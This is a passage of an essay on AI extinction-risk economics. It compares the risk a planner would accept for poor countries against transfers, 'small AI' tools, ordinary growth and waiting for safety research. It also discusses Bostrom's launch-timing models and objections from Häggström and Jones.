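The world average is 240 without the AI and would be 350 if the AI brought everyone unlimited consumption. Equal sharing would achieve 32 of those 110 additional units with no risk of extinction. A planner in that more equal world would still use the AI if its risk of extinction were below 22%, compared with 31% in the world without equal sharing.

Equal sharing would cut Americans' consumption by two-thirds, and the calculation assumes that everyone would keep producing as much as before. The result is an upper limit on what transfers could do, not a proposal. The next table compares it with the effect of an AI that raises growth to 10% everywhere.

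| Curvature (γ) | Equal sharing as a share of the AI's gain | World cutoff now | World cutoff after equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 42% | 41% |
| 1.25 | 14% | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 43% | 23% | 16% |

Transfers do the most good when curvature is high, which is also when the planner is most willing to take more risk than the rich country would. At a curvature of 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to the person on $8,000 as to the American. That difference is an equally good reason to send money to poor countries as to accept a risky AI. With log utility (a curvature of 1), transfers achieve little compared with decades of fast growth.

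A more realistic transfer would be 1% of rich people's consumption every year from now on. Each American would give $400, and each person on $8,000 would get about $71. At a curvature of 2, the poorer person would gain 1.09 units and the American would lose 0.25, so the world average would rise by 0.89. In a world without the AI, a 0.37% chance of extinction would do as much harm as the transfer does good. The transfer is well worth making, but it would lower the planner's cutoff by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

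The money would do more good if it went only to the poorest. In a world of eight billion people, the rich 15% would raise $480 billion a year. Dividing this among the 811 million people living on less than $3 a day would give each about $590, increasing the consumption of someone on $800 a year by almost three-quarters. With log utility, and if the payment grew along with their other income, this person would gain 14% as much as they would from 10% growth.

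But finding the poorest people is difficult. The World Bank describes a cash programme in Bangladesh where a survey of what households owned identified 52% of the poor, while an AI model using mobile phone records identified only 32%.

Politics limits transfers much more than administration does. In 1970, the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and only a few have ever done so. $400 from each American would be about 0.5% of US GDP, a larger share than rich countries as a group have given in any year since 1970.

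If rich countries won't give the money, a planner can't treat it as a real alternative, so premise 5 passes this first test. But their reluctance weakens premise 4, because some ways of spreading AI's gains also depend on rich countries giving money away. A government that refuses to spend 1% of its people's consumption on the global poor is also in a weak position to argue that concern for them justifies a 20% risk of killing everyone.

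Transfers would help poor countries more after a successful AI than before it. Suppose the AI raised growth to 10% in the rich country and left it at 2% in the poor one. If the rich country then gave away 1% of its consumption every year, the poor country would eventually receive enormous sums. At a curvature of 2, its people would get about a fifth of what they would have gained from 10% growth of their own. A planner would accept more risk for them than the rich country would accept for itself if they got more than a seventh. At a curvature of 1.25, the rich country would have to give 6% or 7% of its consumption. Poor countries would need a binding promise of transfers before anyone switched the AI on, since they would have little to bargain with afterwards.

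### Using the AI that already exists

The World Bank recommends "small AI", its term for tools that work where electricity, internet access and money are scarce. Some are small models that run offline on a phone. Others let people reach a large model in a data centre by text message or phone call.

These tools are not the systems that people fear will cause extinction. Jones traces that danger to a possible AI that is smarter than humans and does not share their goals, and a program that recognises diseased leaves is nothing like that. If such tools could deliver most of what poor countries hope to gain from AI, those countries would have little reason to accept the risks of a much more powerful system.

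AI has produced some impressive results in farming. In the Indian state of Telangana, some farmers who received AI forecasts of the monsoon spent up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560. According to the World Bank, the forecasts brought benefits more than half as large as those of big irrigation schemes. Training a weather model takes a lot of computing power, but a laptop may be enough to run it. Nuru, an offline phone app, diagnosed crop disease from photographs of leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did.

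In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor called Rori teaches by text message. Students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months learned about an extra year's worth of mathematics, for around $5 each. Other tutors have done less well. Across six studies in five countries, the average gain was about half a year of schooling, and some estimates were below zero. In Turkey, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it than students who had never used one, apparently because they had let it do the work. A version designed to make students think largely avoided this problem.

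Mistakes do the most harm in health care, where the results are mixed. AI screening for an eye disease caused by diabetes let clinics in Bangladesh check 39.5% more patients a day. In Sierra Leone, a system for managing medical supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19%. But when health workers in Nigeria screened for tuberculosis with AI-read X-rays as well as questions about symptoms, they found only eight more cases, at a much higher cost.

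A large trial of AI advice for clinicians also found no clear benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that the AI help was safe and that any benefit was probably modest.

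Few other studies are this informative. The World Bank found nearly 10,000 papers on AI in health care, but only 17 of them measured how a tool for frontline workers in a poor setting affected patients, the care they received or its cost.

### How much of the gain needs more powerful AI

A year of extra mathematics for $5 is an excellent bargain, but it does not amount to 10% growth. In the World Bank's most optimistic forecast, AI raises annual growth in developing countries by 0.8 percentage points during the 2020s. If that boost lasted forever, it would raise growth for the person on $8,000 from 2% to 2.8%. The table shows how this would change the extinction risk they would accept for 10% growth. The last column shows the risk they would accept if their country reached 5% growth by ordinary means, such as better roads, schools and factories.

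| Curvature (γ) | Share of the gain from 10% growth that 2.8% growth provides | Cutoff if growth is 2% without the risky AI | Cutoff at 2.8% | Cutoff at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 43% | 38% | 27% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 29% | 24% | 14% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 20% | 10% |

On these figures, existing kinds of AI would provide between a tenth and a quarter of the possible gain. Ordinary economic growth could provide much more. A country that can sustain 5% growth, as China did for decades, would get half or more of the gain at curvatures of 1.25 and 2, so it has much less reason to gamble. The case for premise 5 is stronger for countries that have tried and failed to grow quickly.

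The forecast may understate what existing AI could do, because poor countries have barely begun to use it. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. But much of what holds them back is poor infrastructure and schooling. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity, two-thirds lack consistent internet access, and 89% of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Tools from abroad may also give bad advice. In Nigeria, one trained on medical records from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

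A total halt to work on advanced AI would also slow the progress of small AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the smallest model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT shrank from 540 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to 3.8 billion, and the price of using a model at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents. Developers often build small tools by adapting larger models, so better large models tend to lead to better small ones. PROMPTS, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, uses a Swahili model adapted from one that Meta released in the United States.

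Still, many kinds of AI fall between a program that reads X-rays and one that could replace every worker. Developers could keep shrinking and adapting today's models without building anything more dangerous. They might also build systems that are far better than humans at one useful task, such as designing medicines, though some specialised systems could help people make biological weapons. The gains that seem to require the most powerful AI are the automation of nearly all work and perhaps a cure for ageing. Jones's 10% growth assumes something close to that level of automation, while Bostrom's case for moving quickly depends mainly on curing ageing.

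### Waiting while safety improves

Unlike the other alternatives, waiting could eventually deliver the whole gain. Suppose an AI would bring unlimited consumption but, if deployed today, would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. At a curvature of 2, the person on $8,000 would rather take that chance than never have the AI. But they would prefer to wait a year if that cut the risk below 19%, or ten years if it cut the risk below 10%. Gan's estimate that a year of safety research could cut a 75% risk to 8% is very optimistic, but waiting could be worthwhile even if progress were much slower.

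Bostrom thinks such calculations leave out too much of the harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die before one arrives.

He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. On average, he assumes, these people have 40 years left. With superintelligence, their risk of death could stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, they would live longer on average with a launch as long as the chance of extinction was below

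1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The more useful model allows for delay. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The risk of extinction starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as researchers make progress, so after t years it is

p₀ × e^(−rt)

Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

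(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this works out at 19%. At that point, another year of delay would lower the chance of extinction by about two percentage points, no longer enough to make up for the deaths during that year. The table gives the best delay in years for various starting risks, calculated from Bostrom's formula.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
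|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research achieves almost nothing, people gain little by waiting, and if it works very quickly, they don't need to wait long.

Bostrom then asks when a pause would help most. He expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can test it and use it in their work. In many of the cases he models, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting the system into wide use. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers don't know at first how dangerous the system is, and they learn more by testing it. The best launch date then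 depends on the results, and is sooner if the system keeps passing its tests and later if it keeps failing.

### Why priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch

In Bostrom's models, a successful launch can make life better as well as longer. Suppose people count each future year 3% less than the one before, a launch now would carry a 50% risk of death, and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year. Someone whose life would become twice as good after a successful launch should want to wait 6.7 years, compared with 4.1 years for someone whose life would become ten times as good. The best delay never falls below 3.6 years, however good life after the launch might be, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

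Poor health can affect how long a person should want to wait more than poverty does. Someone with ten years left to live, whose life would become twice as good, should want to wait only three months.

Poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, and old and sick people may not survive a delay. A planner who gives extra weight to the worse off therefore gives extra weight to many of the people who want an early launch. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average, so their youth does not mean they can wait longer.

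The result also depends on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, priority goes to the old, and the launch should come sooner. But if about seventy years make a full life and further years add little, priority goes to the young, who could lose the most from an early launch, so it should come later. Bostrom rejects this second view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

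Bostrom's argument is about the timing of longer life, and it supports premise 5 only if poor countries share in the new medicine. Getting it ten years late makes little difference to someone whose life would become ten times as good, because the benefits last for centuries. Their best delay before launch rises from 4.1 years to 4.5. If the medicine never reached them, they should never want the launch.

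Cheaper ways of saving lives also weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom accepts that if fewer people were dying anyway, it would make sense to wait longer for a safe launch. He has in mind a breakthrough against ageing, but in poor countries many people die of diseases that rich countries already know how to prevent or treat. Transfers and small AI could save some of these people while safety research continued. This would provide part of the gain directly, and fewer people would die during the wait for the rest.

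### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom leaves out future people. Bostrom acknowledges this and says he will analyse their interests in later work. He also writes that his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a kind of deniability clause. He worries that politicians and AI companies will remember the advice to hurry and forget the assumption behind it.

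Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live, but mostly ignores what they want. Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%. Bostrom does consider that people care about their families, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, because grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live long enough to benefit. But this covers only concern for people alive today, and many parents also want humanity to continue after their children are dead.

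Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Because most people live outside rich countries, this rule would give poor countries a large say. It would also mean asking poor people what they would accept instead of guessing. Nobody asks the people who die during a delay for their consent either, but failing to save people from old age is morally different from exposing them to a new danger, and Bostrom's calculation treats the two kinds of death alike.

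The model also omits outcomes that might be worse than extinction, such as a few people using the superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently. Adding such an outcome would make waiting more attractive if delay made it less likely.

Bostrom's better arguments against a pause concern how real governments would carry one out. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. A pause that came too early might achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to try again. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These are reasons to design and time a pause carefully, but they don't show that a poor country would gain by hurrying.

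### Counting people not yet born

Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to future generations. As he notes in the new paper, he showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile from their point of view if it made extinction less likely. Jones's formula leads to similar caution.

The examples so far use a discount rate of 2%, at which welfare a century from now counts for about 14% as much as the same welfare today. A lower rate gives more weight to people not yet born. The table shows the cutoffs for an AI that brings unlimited consumption to everyone, at a curvature of 2.

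| Discount rate | Average American | Person on $8,000 | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 36% | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 14% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 3% |

The cutoffs fall towards zero because poverty would eventually end without the AI, while extinction is permanent. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, a population living on $8,000 would reach today's American average in about 80 years. The AI would spare several generations from poverty, but it would add little to the lives of people born centuries later, who would be rich anyway. Extinction would deprive all of those people of their lives.

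For the population on $8,000, lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.5% raises the gain from the AI from 125 units to 200, and the welfare at stake from 350 units to 1,400. As the rate falls further toward zero, the gain never exceeds 250 units, while the welfare at stake grows without limit.

This reasoning depends on baseline growth. If a country would otherwise stay on $8,000 forever, the formula gives a cutoff of 71% at any discount rate, because each future generation would need the AI as much as the present one. With growth of 1% a year and a discount rate of 0.5%, the cutoff is 24%. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for a country with no other way out of poverty. But no country seems likely to stay equally poor for thousands of years while the rest of the world has technology it could copy.

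Jones finds the opposite result if the AI halves ordinary mortality as well as bringing unlimited consumption. At a curvature of 2, greater concern for the future then raises the American's cutoff from 30% to 91%. He keeps the birth rate the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. A planner who hardly discounts the future places enormous value on the additional people.

In that case, the person on $8,000 would have a cutoff of 92%, almost the same as the American's. When nearly all of the benefit comes from longer life, diminishing marginal utility no longer gives rich and poor people different reasons to gamble. The 91% also depends heavily on population growth. In another example, Jones keeps the number of births each year constant and doubles everyone's lifespan. A planner who doesn't discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

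These high cutoffs come from comparing launching the AI with never using it, so they don't show that anyone should launch it now. A planner who cares about distant generations has more reason to wait for a safer version. At a discount rate of 2%, a ten-year wait is worthwhile for the person on $8,000 only if it cuts the risk from 20% to below 10%, but at 0.5% it only has to cut the risk to below 17.7%. Ten more years of poverty and ordinary deaths would be a serious loss, but later generations could have both the AI's benefits and a better chance of being born.
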